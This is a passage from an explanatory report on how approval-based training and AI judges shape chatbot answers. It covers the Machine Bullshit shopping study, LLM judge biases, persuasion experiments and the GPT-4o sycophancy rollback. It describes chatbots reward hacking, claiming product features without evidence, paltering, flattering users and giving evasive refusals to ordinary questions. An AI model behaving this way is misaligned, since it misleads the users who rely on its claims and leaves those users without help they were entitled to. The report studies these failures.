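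One judge, Qwen3-8B, chose the wrong answer in about 37% of the original pairs. This rose to 47% when the wrong answer was more elaborate and to 41% when it appealed to a preference for numbers. Lai and colleagues counted any increase as a bias, but the four-point rise amounts to only about 25 pairs.

Length accounts for some, and perhaps most, of these increases. In a separate check with two other judges, rewriting the worse answers raised the error rate by 20 to 22 points. When the researchers cut the rewritten answers back to the length of the originals, the increase shrank to between 1 and 3 points. The cuts also removed some of the added material, so this check can't separate the effect of length from that of detail.

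### Specific advice and caution

Lai and colleagues also looked for what they call action bias, a preference for specific instructions over answers that urge caution or professional help. Rewriting the wrong answers to appeal to this preference raised Qwen3-8B's error rate from 36.7% to 40.5%. A related rewrite, which emphasised information the user could act on, raised it from 36.6% to 41.8%.

These figures are weak evidence about risky advice. The questions had correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming, so the judge wasn't choosing between, for example, a precise drug dose and a suggestion to see a doctor. Movva and colleagues found that people usually favour practical answers, which makes a preference for specific but risky advice plausible, but practical advice is often the better choice. A proper test would need questions where the specific advice is wrong or dangerous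 and the cautious answer is right.

Lai and colleagues' method also produced contradictory descriptions of a single judge, a small Qwen model. In one, the judge preferred detailed but false answers to accurate ones with less detail, and in the other it preferred simple explanations to more accurate but complex ones. A language model wrote these descriptions after reading the judge's explanations of its mistakes, so they may describe individual errors better than general preferences.

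### When citations count against an answer

If detail is added only to the worse answer and a judge still chooses the better one, the judge may have recognized that the detail didn't improve the answer, or it may penalize added detail in general. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, could distinguish these explanations for citations because they added citations to each answer in turn.

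They used 150 questions, each with two answers, one labelled better and the other worse in an existing dataset. They added an invented book reference, web address or quotation to one answer at a time. The table shows how often the judges chose the answer labelled better.

| Judge | No citation | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
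| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| Five judges from 2026 (median) | 67% | 89% | 31% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the citations, while GPT-4o and the newer judges, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, penalised them. The 2026 judges mostly chose whichever answer lacked the citation, so they would have scored 89% accuracy if Lukassen and colleagues had put citations only on the worse answers. Some judges in Zhou and colleagues' test could have had low error rates for the same reason, since the added detail was always on the worse answer.

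Avoiding these citations may have been sensible, because they were all invented and Lukassen and colleagues say that some were implausible. A test with real citations would show whether the judges avoid only false citations or citations in general.

The newer judges didn't reward a warm tone either. When the better answer to a mathematics or science question was rewritten to sound cheerful, the typical 2026 judge changed its verdict 44% of the time. The rewriting may have made the explanation less clear, but a preference for emotional language would have had the opposite effect. Lukassen and colleagues didn't test reward models, which may behave differently.

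### More claims, more persuasion

Research on political persuasion suggests that detail influences people even when it is less reliable. In experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for positions on political issues to nearly 77,000 people in the UK. They randomly assigned the model one of eight instructions on how to persuade.

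An instruction to provide facts and evidence moved opinions the most, by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The strategy closest to a glittering generality was moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values. It did worse than the plain instruction.

Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. However, the researchers varied the instructions rather than the number of claims, so other differences between the conversations may have contributed to the gains in persuasion.

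When a reward model trained to predict persuasion chooses the replies, extra claims explain only part of the gain in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues had language models write at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one the reward model predicted would be most persuasive. With openly available models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points of the gain.

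A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with elite debaters, then coached the debaters with the AI that had beaten them. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because about 1.6 more claims per conversation, at 0.30 points each, would add only half a point, too little for the experiment to detect.

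The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and messages of about 50 words. In the earlier contest, its messages had averaged 294 words. The amount of material therefore seems to matter, although shorter messages also leave less room to explain and to answer objections.

Newer chatbots may make even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 experiments. It used the same persuasion instruction and some of the same issues, so the newer model is the most likely reason for the increase.

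These experiments measured persuasion, or whether people moved towards a position the researchers had chosen, whereas a rater picks the answer they like better. A chatbot that agrees with everything a user believes might win approval without changing the user's mind. The results show that a large number of claims can influence people who don't check them, but not that raters would prefer an answer full of claims to a vague one.

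### How both preferences could be real

A typical reward model can't look up a claim, so its score may depend partly on features that good answers tend to share, such as breadth. The vague answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test covered more topics, while the worse answers in the concreteness tests had the numbers and technical terms. Reward models might respond to breadth in the first case and to apparent expertise in the second, without generally preferring vagueness or detail. Confidence may similarly raise human ratings, since Prolific's HUMAINE data suggest that raters favour unfounded certainty.

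None of these studies tests this explanation, but results from one developer's reward models fit it. Bharadwaj and colleagues' four models slightly favoured vague answers. Zhou and colleagues' test included an older Skywork reward model trained on a version of the same preference collection. When the worse answer gained details and the better one lost them, 18% of the Skywork model's correct verdicts became wrong. If training on the collection had made the model penalise detail in general, this change should have made the better answer easier to pick.

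Some of the apparent conflict may also come from how researchers build the tests. They usually put the feature they suspect of causing bias in the answer that should lose. A reward model unaffected by specificity might then pick the vague answer half the time in one test and the falsely detailed answer half the time in another, and so appear to have two opposite biases when it has neither. The reward model that ranked 8 of Park and colleagues' 14 pairs correctly could be an example.

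### Crossing specificity with accuracy

Researchers could separate these possibilities by writing several answers to each question, varying specificity and accuracy independently. For a question about exercise, the accurate specific answer might give the recommended number of minutes per week, and the inaccurate one might give a different but equally plausible number. A vague answer would say only that regular activity is good for health. The table shows which answer each of three kinds of scorer would choose.

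| Comparison | Scorer that checks facts and values useful detail | Scorer that likes detail | Scorer that likes vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and accurate, or vague and accurate | Specific | Specific | Vague |
| Specific and inaccurate, or vague and accurate | Vague | Specific | Vague |
| Specific and accurate, or specific and inaccurate | Accurate | No preference | No preference |

No single comparison is enough to judge a scorer. A scorer that favours vague answers would pass the middle test perfectly, because the vague answer there is also the accurate one. The top test has the same problem with scorers that favour detail. The bottom test shows whether the scorer can distinguish accurate from inaccurate answers when both are equally specific.

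Lukassen and colleagues' citation test has part of this design, but it relies on a dataset's labels for which answers are better, not on verified answers. A full test would need independent fact-checking, plausible false details, and answers matched in length, formatting and confidence.

Researchers could test whether breadth matters by writing each answer in two versions, one about a single benefit of exercise and one about several. If a reward model preferred vague answers only when they covered more benefits, breadth would be the likely cause. Researchers could also have people judge the same answers, giving only some people time to look up the claims, to see whether checking changes which kind of answer people prefer.

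## Do models trained on approval become vaguer?

Training on approval can make chatbots vaguer, but it seems to encourage other faults at least as much. In the most detailed experiment so far, two small chatbots trained to please shoppers gave emptier and more evasive answers, but their misleading and unsupported claims increased even more. Another AI model played the shoppers, so the experiment doesn't directly show what human approval would do. Larger chatbots trained on human feedback have become evasive in one case and flattering in another. Studies of recent chatbots find plenty of reassurance and stock advice, but they don't show that training on approval made the answers vaguer.

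### A shop assistant trained to please

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots before and after RLHF in a simulated online shop. A customer wants the cheapest product with a particular feature, such as a TV with 8K resolution. The shop offers three options, and the chatbot has a list of eight features for each, which sometimes leaves a feature unspecified. The customer sees at most the prices and depends on the chatbot for everything else.

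The chatbots were Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, small models from 2023 and 2024. The same group had trained them without human feedback for an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It read conversations with two shops' chatbots and chose which shop's service was more satisfactory. The training data contained 10,000 of these choices. The group trained some versions against a reward model and others directly on the choices, and both methods led customers to worse purchases.

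The group checked the simulated customer by giving 10 of the scenarios to people, with 30 participants judging each. In all 10, the majority preferred the same shop as the simulated customer. But 10 scenarios is a small sample, and a simulator that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still get all 10 right about one time in nine.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compared 530 people with GPT-4o simulations of them, gives a further reason for caution. The simulations reproduced people's overall ranking of four chatbots but predicted individual choices poorly.

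### Vague, misleading and unsupported answers

An AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, labelled the chatbots' answers for four faults:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent, appealing text that adds no substance.
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers and unnamed authorities, such as "experts believe", that avoid a firm statement.
- Paltering is misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks.
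- Unverified claims are confident statements made without evidence.

The table shows how many percentage points each fault rose by after training. Empty rhetoric and weasel words are forms of vagueness, while paltering and unverified claims can be specific. BullshitEval is a set of 2,400 scenarios in which assistants in 100 roles give advice or recommend products.

| Fault | Shopping | BullshitEval | Political questions |
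|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Weasel words | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Paltering | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

In shopping conversations, vagueness increased, but misleading and unsupported claims increased more. The chatbots were trained only on these conversations, so the other two columns show how far the changes spread to other tasks. On BullshitEval, all four faults increased by similar amounts. On political questions, weasel words increased more than twice as much as paltering or unverified claims.

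The kind of question may explain the difference. A customer who asks which TV has 8K resolution wants the name of a TV, which a vague answer doesn't give. A question about a disputed policy leaves more room for an answer that commits to nothing.

The simulated customer also couldn't see the feature list, so it had almost no way to catch a false claim. Specific answers have the advantage in that situation, according to the earlier error-checking calculation. After training, more than 80% of the answers earned the top satisfaction rating, even though many were misleading.

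### Fewer admissions of ignorance

Liang and colleagues also examined what the chatbots claimed about the feature the customer had asked for. They made 3,600 scenarios in equal thirds. The cheapest product had the feature in one third and lacked it in another, and in the rest the chatbot had no information about it. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

| Cheapest product | Claimed it had the feature: before | After | Uncertain: before | After |
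|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

The chatbots became less vague and less honest on the question that mattered most to the customer. Averaged over the three conditions, uncertain answers fell from 32% to 6%. Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way, and its positive claims rose from 22.3% to 79.1% when it had no information.

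Weasel words could increase at the same time because the chatbots used them to suggest features they had no information about. In one example, the customer needed a TV with HDR, a display feature, but the list didn't include this information for any of the three TVs. Before training, the chatbot said the information was missing. After training, it described two of the TVs as "likely to have HDR capability", which sounded careful but was unsupported.

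Another example comes closer to a glittering generality. The customer insisted on an OLED screen, but the list didn't specify the screen type for two of the TVs. The untrained chatbot made clear that this information was missing. The trained chatbot answered that these TVs could offer "superior picture quality with deeper blacks, more vibrant colors". It never claimed that either TV had an OLED screen, but a hopeful customer could easily assume so.

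Training might have confused the chatbots about the products, or it might have made them stop reporting what they had read. To find out, Liang and colleagues asked each chatbot directly whether a product had the feature, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as a stand-in for its belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index", named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth:

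index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the chatbot's beliefs and its claims to customers. An index of 0 means the claims follow the beliefs exactly, and 1 means the two are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the chatbots could still tell which products had the feature but had become less committed to reporting it. The index doesn't measure vagueness, since a chatbot that confidently promised the feature almost every time would also score close to 1.

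### Which faults harmed customers?

The researchers scored each purchase. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. They then estimated how each fault affected the score:

score = β₀ + β_E·E + β_W·W + β_P·P + β_U·U + error

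E, W, P and U stand for empty rhetoric, weasel words, paltering and unverified claims. Each is 1 if the answer has that fault and 0 if it doesn't.

| Fault | Effect on the score before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |

After training, paltering did the most harm. Its effect was nearly as large as the difference between buying nothing and buying an unsuitable product. Liang and colleagues found that empty rhetoric had no significant effect before or after training.

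Empty answers may still do harm in other settings. The score here depends only on the price and on whether the product has one feature, and a few flattering adjectives don't change either. It wouldn't measure the loss to someone who asks how to lower their blood pressure and gets platitudes instead of useful advice.

The group also tested a trained chatbot on people. They gave it an average rating of 3.74 out of 5 before learning whether their purchase met their needs and 2.65 afterwards, and 64% regretted the purchase. However, other participants gave almost the same rating before learning the outcome, 3.69, to a more truthful chatbot trained on feedback given after the outcome. Real shoppers might therefore have rewarded false promises less than the simulated customer did.

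### Disagreement about emptiness

People often disagree about whether an answer is empty or evasive. Liang and colleagues asked 1,200 participants to look for the four faults in 30 answers, with ten people judging each answer for each fault. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.18 for both empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words.

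The AI judge matched the majority of participants on 90% of answers for unverified claims, 83% for weasel words, and 70% each for empty rhetoric and paltering. For weasel words, one label was much more common than the other, so a judge could score well by giving it nearly every time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.80 for unverified claims but only 0.21 for weasel words.

In a second study, participants agreed with the judge at least 89% of the time on each fault, but they had already read its reasoning, which probably influenced them.

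Random labelling errors would tend to hide an increase after training rather than create one, so a consistent error is more worrying. The judge may have marked well-founded hedges as faults, because its instructions list "some", "many", "might" and "could" as signs of weasel words. The evidence is strongest for the rise in unverified claims, which the separate comparison with the feature lists also supports, and weakest for the rise in weasel words.

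### Weasel words in politics

Liang and colleagues also gave political questions to five larger models, most of them from 2024. When the questions asked for opinions, the judge found weasel words in 36% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers and 83% of GPT-4o-mini's. The researchers had no earlier versions of these models for comparison, so the figures don't show that training on approval caused the weasel words.

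Some of this language may be proper neutrality. A chatbot that serves people of all political views has good reason not to take a side on abortion, and "many people believe" can be an accurate description of a disagreement. But a neutral answer can still explain what each side wants and what evidence it relies on, which is much more informative than just calling the issue "complex."

The need to stay neutral is a weaker reason for vague wording when the question is factual. GPT-4o-mini used weasel words in 91% of its answers to one set of questions about conspiracy theories, though the judge might have flagged an otherwise firm rebuttal for including the phrase "some people claim".

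Empty rhetoric became more common when the prompt included a left-wing or right-wing viewpoint. It rose from 4% to 36% of answers for Llama-3.3-70b and from 9% to 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

### From evasion to reassurance

An early Anthropic chatbot became evasive because human raters rewarded evasion. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company had trained it with RLHF to be both helpful and harmless. It often answered sensitive questions with stock phrases such as "I can't answer that", and after one objectionable request it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

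The company had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless of two answers, and an answer with no content is harmless. In later comparisons, it told them to prefer the more thoughtful answer when both were equally harmless. By this standard, the chatbot's harmlessness score fell late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that the chatbot was becoming more evasive, since its reward model had learned from the earlier comparisons.

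Here, human approval clearly made a chatbot less informative. But the crowdworkers were following an instruction about harm, so their choices don't show that they liked uninformative answers. Flat refusals also lack the appeal of a glittering generality.

Bai and colleagues then replaced the human judgements of harm with those of an AI model that followed written principles. The resulting chatbot was almost never evasive. But when they trained it for too long, it began adding reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts. For example, when asked about white superiority, it firmly rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

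Such phrases are warm and fit almost any question, much like glittering generalities. They also resemble the overvalued phrase in the earlier invented example, where strong training fills a chatbot's answers with it. But an AI model judged harmlessness, so the phrases don't show what people would have rewarded. They also accompanied a definite answer instead of replacing it.

### The GPT-4o rollback

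In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company called the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

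One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

User approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, so the company released it even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before the release.

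OpenAI's account is about sycophancy and doesn't mention vagueness. A sycophantic reply can be very specific, such as one encouraging a user to quit their job tomorrow. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode can't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

PRISM-X better isolates the effect of human preferences, and it shows that training on them can make a chatbot more approval-seeking. Kirk and colleagues trained a Llama model further on people's ratings, then invited some of those people back to compare the results. Participants preferred the newly trained versions to the original, but those versions were also wordier, more sycophantic and more relationship-seeking.

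### Stock phrases and reassurance in recent chatbots

Researchers have no standard measure of vagueness. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) measures how much information a text contains, partly by its density of ideas. But "Exercise supports health and enhances well-being" packs several ideas into a few words and still commits to little. Studies of recent chatbots mostly measure features that are related to vagueness, and their findings vary:

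- *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. The models recommended consulting a professional in 85% of answers, including 66% of those to prompts written from a clinician's point of view. This may be sensible advice, but it can also be a stock phrase. Disclaimers about not being qualified depended heavily on the model. They appeared in 91% of answers from Qwen 3.5 Plus but in fewer than 2% from 21 other models.
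- In *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026), experts reviewed health advice written by AI. They were positive overall, but found phrases such as "listen to your own body" too ambiguous without examples or further explanation.
- *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found less hedging in AI systems that base their answers on web searches. The habit of hedging therefore depends partly on how a system gets its information.

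People may slightly prefer the words that training on feedback encourages. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), participants chose texts with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Ideal training with τ = 0.1 would turn that preference into odds of about 2.6 to 1. But participants chose texts containing "nuanced" only 46.6% of the time, so they don't prefer all of these words.

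Prompts can also make answers emptier without further training. Liang and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o-mini to reason before answering raised empty rhetoric by 20.9 points on BullshitEval, more than twice the increase that RLHF caused in the small Llama model. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), eight models prompted to adopt a persona often gave advice that sounded warmer but contained less usable guidance than the advice they wrote in the native language.

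*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) studied reassurance in replies to 1,280 situations that people had described on Reddit. An AI judge classified 91.3% to 99.8% of the replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as supportive, compared with 46.2% of human replies. The supportive category covers comfort that also helps people understand their situation and make their own decisions. The researchers had a separate category for comfort that doesn't, so the supportive replies weren't necessarily empty.

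They also tested versions of another model, Olmo-3-7B, from different stages of its training:

| Stage | Supportive replies |
|---|---|
| Before any chatbot training | 26.9% |
| After imitating example answers | 70.2% |
| After training on preferences | 78.2% |
| Final version | 74.0% |

About 43 points of the 47-point rise came before the model had trained on any preferences. Much of its reassuring tone therefore seems to come from imitating examples. Approval could still have contributed indirectly if chatbots trained on approval wrote some of those examples.

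## Where does the comparison with human audiences fail?

The comparison with propaganda explains why vague language could be rewarded, but it is a poor guide to how a reward model scores that language. Speakers and chatbots in training both benefit from approval, and checking claims takes effort in both cases. However, a rater usually has a question to be answered and two answers to compare, and a reward model has no feelings or allegiances that a phrase could appeal to. A propagandist also wants something from the audience, while philosophers disagree about whether a language model can want anything.

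The first three rows of the table are similarities, and the other five are differences.

| | Crowd at a speech | Training on approval | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | Votes or applause | A high score | True by design |
| Checking claims | Takes listeners time | Takes raters time, and a typical reward model can't do it | Tested for raters |
| Varied listeners | Each can read a general phrase in their own way | Each may accept a general answer as a second choice | Tested for voters, reasoned for raters |
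| Alternatives | Usually one speech at a time | Usually two answers side by side | Partly tested |
| Question to answer | Often none | Nearly always | Indirect |
| Loyalty | Virtue words show whose side the speaker is on | One user wants an answer | Reasoned |
| Emotion | Phrases stir feelings | Scores follow patterns in past choices | Partly tested |
| Search | A speaker tries a few phrases | Training tries very many answers | Tested for sycophancy |

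### The shared incentive

Frankfurt (2005) observes in *On Bullshit* that people tend to tolerate bullshit, his term for speech produced without concern for the truth, more readily than lies. He quotes a character in an Eric Ambler novel whose father taught him, "Never tell a lie when you can bullshit your way through." Raters who take points off for errors but not for emptiness similarly reward chatbots for giving empty answers rather than wrong ones.

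### A question and a rival answer

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, raters read a question and two answers, picked one and wrote a short reason. A crowd listening to a speech isn't given a more specific version to compare it with or asked to explain its reaction. Comparing the answers and explaining their choice may have helped the raters notice that the vague answers lacked content. The study can't show how much this helped, because nobody rated an answer on its own.

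Seeing both answers doesn't by itself keep a judge from choosing the vague one. The AI judges in the same study also compared the answers side by side, and they still chose the vague one more often than people did. Voters in the experiments with invented candidates saw both options too, and chose the vague one about half the time.

Whether people asked the question themselves may matter more. In Movva and colleagues' data, people generally preferred useful answers. The main exception was on Reddit, where most voters, like members of a crowd, probably hadn't asked the question. This is only indirect evidence, because Reddit differs from the other datasets in many ways.

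### Loyalty and coalitions

Frankfurt describes a Fourth of July orator who praises "our great and blessed country". The orator doesn't much care what the audience believes about American history, but wants to come across as a patriot. Listeners can therefore learn from virtue words where a speaker's loyalties lie, even when they learn nothing about the subject. Someone who asks a chatbot how to lower their blood pressure doesn't need to know its loyalties.

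A politician may also need vague language to hold a coalition together. Supporters who want different things hear the same speech, so a specific promise to one group can drive another away. A chatbot talks to each user separately, so it can give one a running plan and another a swimming schedule if it can tell from their prompts what they want.

These are arguments rather than experimental results, and they have exceptions. Flattery works a little like a pledge of loyalty, since a chatbot that tells users they are absolutely right appears to be on their side. A company that sells one chatbot to people of every political view also has to avoid alienating any of them, much as a politician has to hold a coalition together. The comparison with political speech is therefore probably closest when users ask about politics.

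### Emotional words without emotion

A word such as "freedom" can stir a listener's feelings, whereas a reward model uses it to calculate a score. The word raises that score only if training has linked words like it to high scores. But the model learns from the choices of people who do have feelings, so its scores can resemble a listener's reactions.

Christian and colleagues found two similarities to human judgement when they tested ten reward models on one-word answers. When the question asked for the greatest thing ever, the scores differed more among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The researchers compare this with framing effects in people, whose judgements also change with the wording of a question. The scores were also broadly in line with human preferences on EloEverything, a website where users compare people, things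 and ideas from Wikipedia.

The comparison can fail when a reward model scores a word by the answers it appeared in during training rather than by what it means to people. The same study found that reward models gave low scores to mentions of groups such as "Black people" and "Jews", possibly as a side effect of training against harmful answers. If these words often appeared in hateful answers that raters rejected, a reward model could learn to penalise the words as well as the hatred. Reward models could give high scores to broad coverage for a similar reason.

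Listeners who hear a word like "democracy" in a speech already have feelings about it from earlier in life. Christian and colleagues found that reward models similarly carry over some associations from pretraining.

### When people aren't fooled

Propaganda works when people approve of it, but in the direct test of vagueness, reward models often chose vague answers that the human labellers had rejected. The models therefore weren't simply copying people who had been fooled. Bharadwaj and colleagues report a similar reversal on average across the five features they studied. The mean correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

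The researchers judged vagueness themselves, but crowdworkers' judgments about length differed from the reward models' scores in the same way. A chatbot may therefore earn a high score without fooling anyone.

### Searching for the winning phrase

Human speakers also search for effective phrases, but training does so on a much larger scale. Frankfurt points out that advertisers and politicians employ experts who use polls, market research and psychological tests to get every word right. Suppose that one phrase in a thousand wins far more approval than it deserves. A speechwriter who tests 20 phrases has about a 2% chance of finding one. A training run that samples 100,000 phrases will find about 100 and make them more common.

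Pollsters test phrases on people, so they find ones that people like. A language model trained with a reward model can learn phrases that score well but that people don't like. Shapira and colleagues showed that a wider search can make sycophancy more common, but they didn't test vagueness.

### Frankfurt's account of bullshit

A propagandist usually knows what a slogan is for, but it is less clear whether a chatbot can have a purpose. Much of the argument about this starts from Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshitting. A liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter ignores the truth and picks statements for their effect. Bullshit can be true, just as a counterfeit can be a perfect copy, because the fault lies in how it was made. Bullshitters hide their purpose by appearing to report facts when they don't care about accuracy.

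Bullshit can be specific. In one of Frankfurt's main examples, Fania Pascal, who had just had her tonsils out, told the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a run-over dog. He replied in disgust that she didn't know how a run-over dog feels. On Frankfurt's reading, she was too specific, adding detail to the claim that she felt bad without caring whether the detail was right. An invented citation can also be specific in this careless way. Conversely, a broad appeal to a shared value isn't bullshit if the speaker means it, as Lincoln did when he defended the Declaration of Independence.

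### Can a chatbot be indifferent to truth?

The philosopher Michael Townsen Hicks and colleagues argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces bullshit. Fisher (2024) explains that they distinguish soft bullshit from hard bullshit. Both show no concern for truth, but only hard bullshit involves an intention to mislead people about the speaker's agenda. They hold that chatbots produce at least the soft kind, whether or not chatbots have minds. A chatbot without intentions can't intend to tell the truth, and they argue in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that if a chatbot does have intentions, it intends to produce convincing, humanlike text.

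Fisher objects that something without a mind can't say anything, so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" aren't greeting anyone. Fisher proposes a definition that requires no mental states, under which a chatbot bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true.

On Fisher's view, a chatbot can stop bullshitting. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond, and got a detailed story. In November, the same prompt produced a reply that there was no record of this. Fisher suggests that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but doesn't know what caused the change. Hicks and colleagues leave less room for improvement, since they say that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it is right.

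In Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023), Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu argue that an algorithm bullshits when its creators design it to impress or persuade without taking care that it is accurate. This definition places the intent with the designers, which keeps people responsible for what they build and avoids any claim about machine minds. It fits reward hacking less well, because the chatbot then does something its developers were trying to avoid. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject the term "bullshit", along with "hallucination" and "confabulation", because they think such metaphors don't help anyone understand factual errors.

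Liang and colleagues argue that a model can itself be a bullshitter in Frankfurt's full sense. They judge its "effective intent" by the outcomes it prioritises and its "effective belief" by how it represents reality internally. Their best evidence is a shopping experiment in which training changed what the chatbots claimed but mostly did not confuse them about the products.

Their experiments with prompts also suggest that models respond to incentives. When they told models to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, all four of the faults they measured became more common. In GPT-4o-mini, empty rhetoric rose by 16.0 percentage points and unverified claims by 26.1. Responding to incentives is much of what people mean by having an aim. However, a prompt about corporate interests may simply make sales language more likely.

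The Bullshit Index can't show whether a chatbot meets Frankfurt's full account of bullshit, because it measures only whether claims follow beliefs, and Frankfurt also requires an attempt to hide one's indifference. The index can also mislead when beliefs hardly vary. GPT-4o scored 0.987 on BullshitEval, close to complete indifference, but this test used only scenarios in which the chatbot had been told of a flaw, such as a fund's high risk. If a chatbot recognised every flaw and always disclosed it, its beliefs and claims would hardly vary, so the index would have no meaningful correlation to measure.

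### Does intent matter for diagnosing reward hacking?

Developers can diagnose reward hacking by checking whether a chatbot's score rose while its answers got worse. They do not need to settle whether it has beliefs or intentions. In the shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues compared the product facts given to the chatbot with its claims to customers. The association between them fell from 0.575 before training to 0.269 afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1.

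Something like belief does matter when developers are working out why a chatbot has stopped reporting the facts. If training has confused the chatbot about the facts, they need to restore its knowledge. If it still represents the facts correctly but no longer reports them, they need to change what training rewards. This distinction is useful even if the model's internal probabilities aren't beliefs in the human sense.

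Checking a chatbot's claims against the facts or against its own beliefs will not catch an answer that is merely vague. If the chatbot says only that a TV offers "a premium viewing experience", it makes no definite claim to check. To detect vagueness, developers have to compare the reward model's scores with the judgements of people who know what a useful answer would contain.

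## When is a less specific answer the more accurate one?

A less specific answer is more accurate when the extra detail would be a guess. Someone who knows the decade of an event but not the year should give the decade, so penalising every broad answer would penalise some good ones. Rewarding accuracy alone doesn't work, because a chatbot can be right more often by saying less. Researchers have built systems that match an answer's detail to what the model knows, but some of these systems leave many answers empty. Nobody has a fully reliable measure of how specific an answer is.

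### Five answers to one question

In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. The year is correct, but the model was evidently guessing the day. The table compares one of its guesses with four alternatives.

| Kind of answer | Example | What the user learns |
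|---|---|---|
| Unsupported detail | "On 22 March 1958." | A false date |
| Coarser true claim | "In 1958." | The year |
| Calibrated hedge | "Probably in 1958. I'm about 80% sure." | The likely year, and how far to trust it |
| Open refusal | "I don't know." | To look elsewhere |
| Empty statement | "He was born at a time of great change." | Nothing |

An unsure speaker can keep a claim and add a calibrated hedge, whose stated confidence matches the chance of being right, or can make a less specific claim instead. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, point out that putting "probably" before a full date doesn't tell the reader whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. Answering "in 1958" shows that the speaker is confident of the year but not of the day or month.

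Coarse and empty answers can look alike. Yona and colleagues told them apart by removing the name from the question and asking whether someone could still give the answer. "Earth" is a trivial answer to "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" because it fits everybody, much as Forer's personality sketch fitted all his students. "A time of great change" also fails this test, while "1958" passes.

Raters may not reward these differences. Since they often dislike expressions of uncertainty, an honest "I don't know" could lose to the empty statement.

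### Grading several levels of detail

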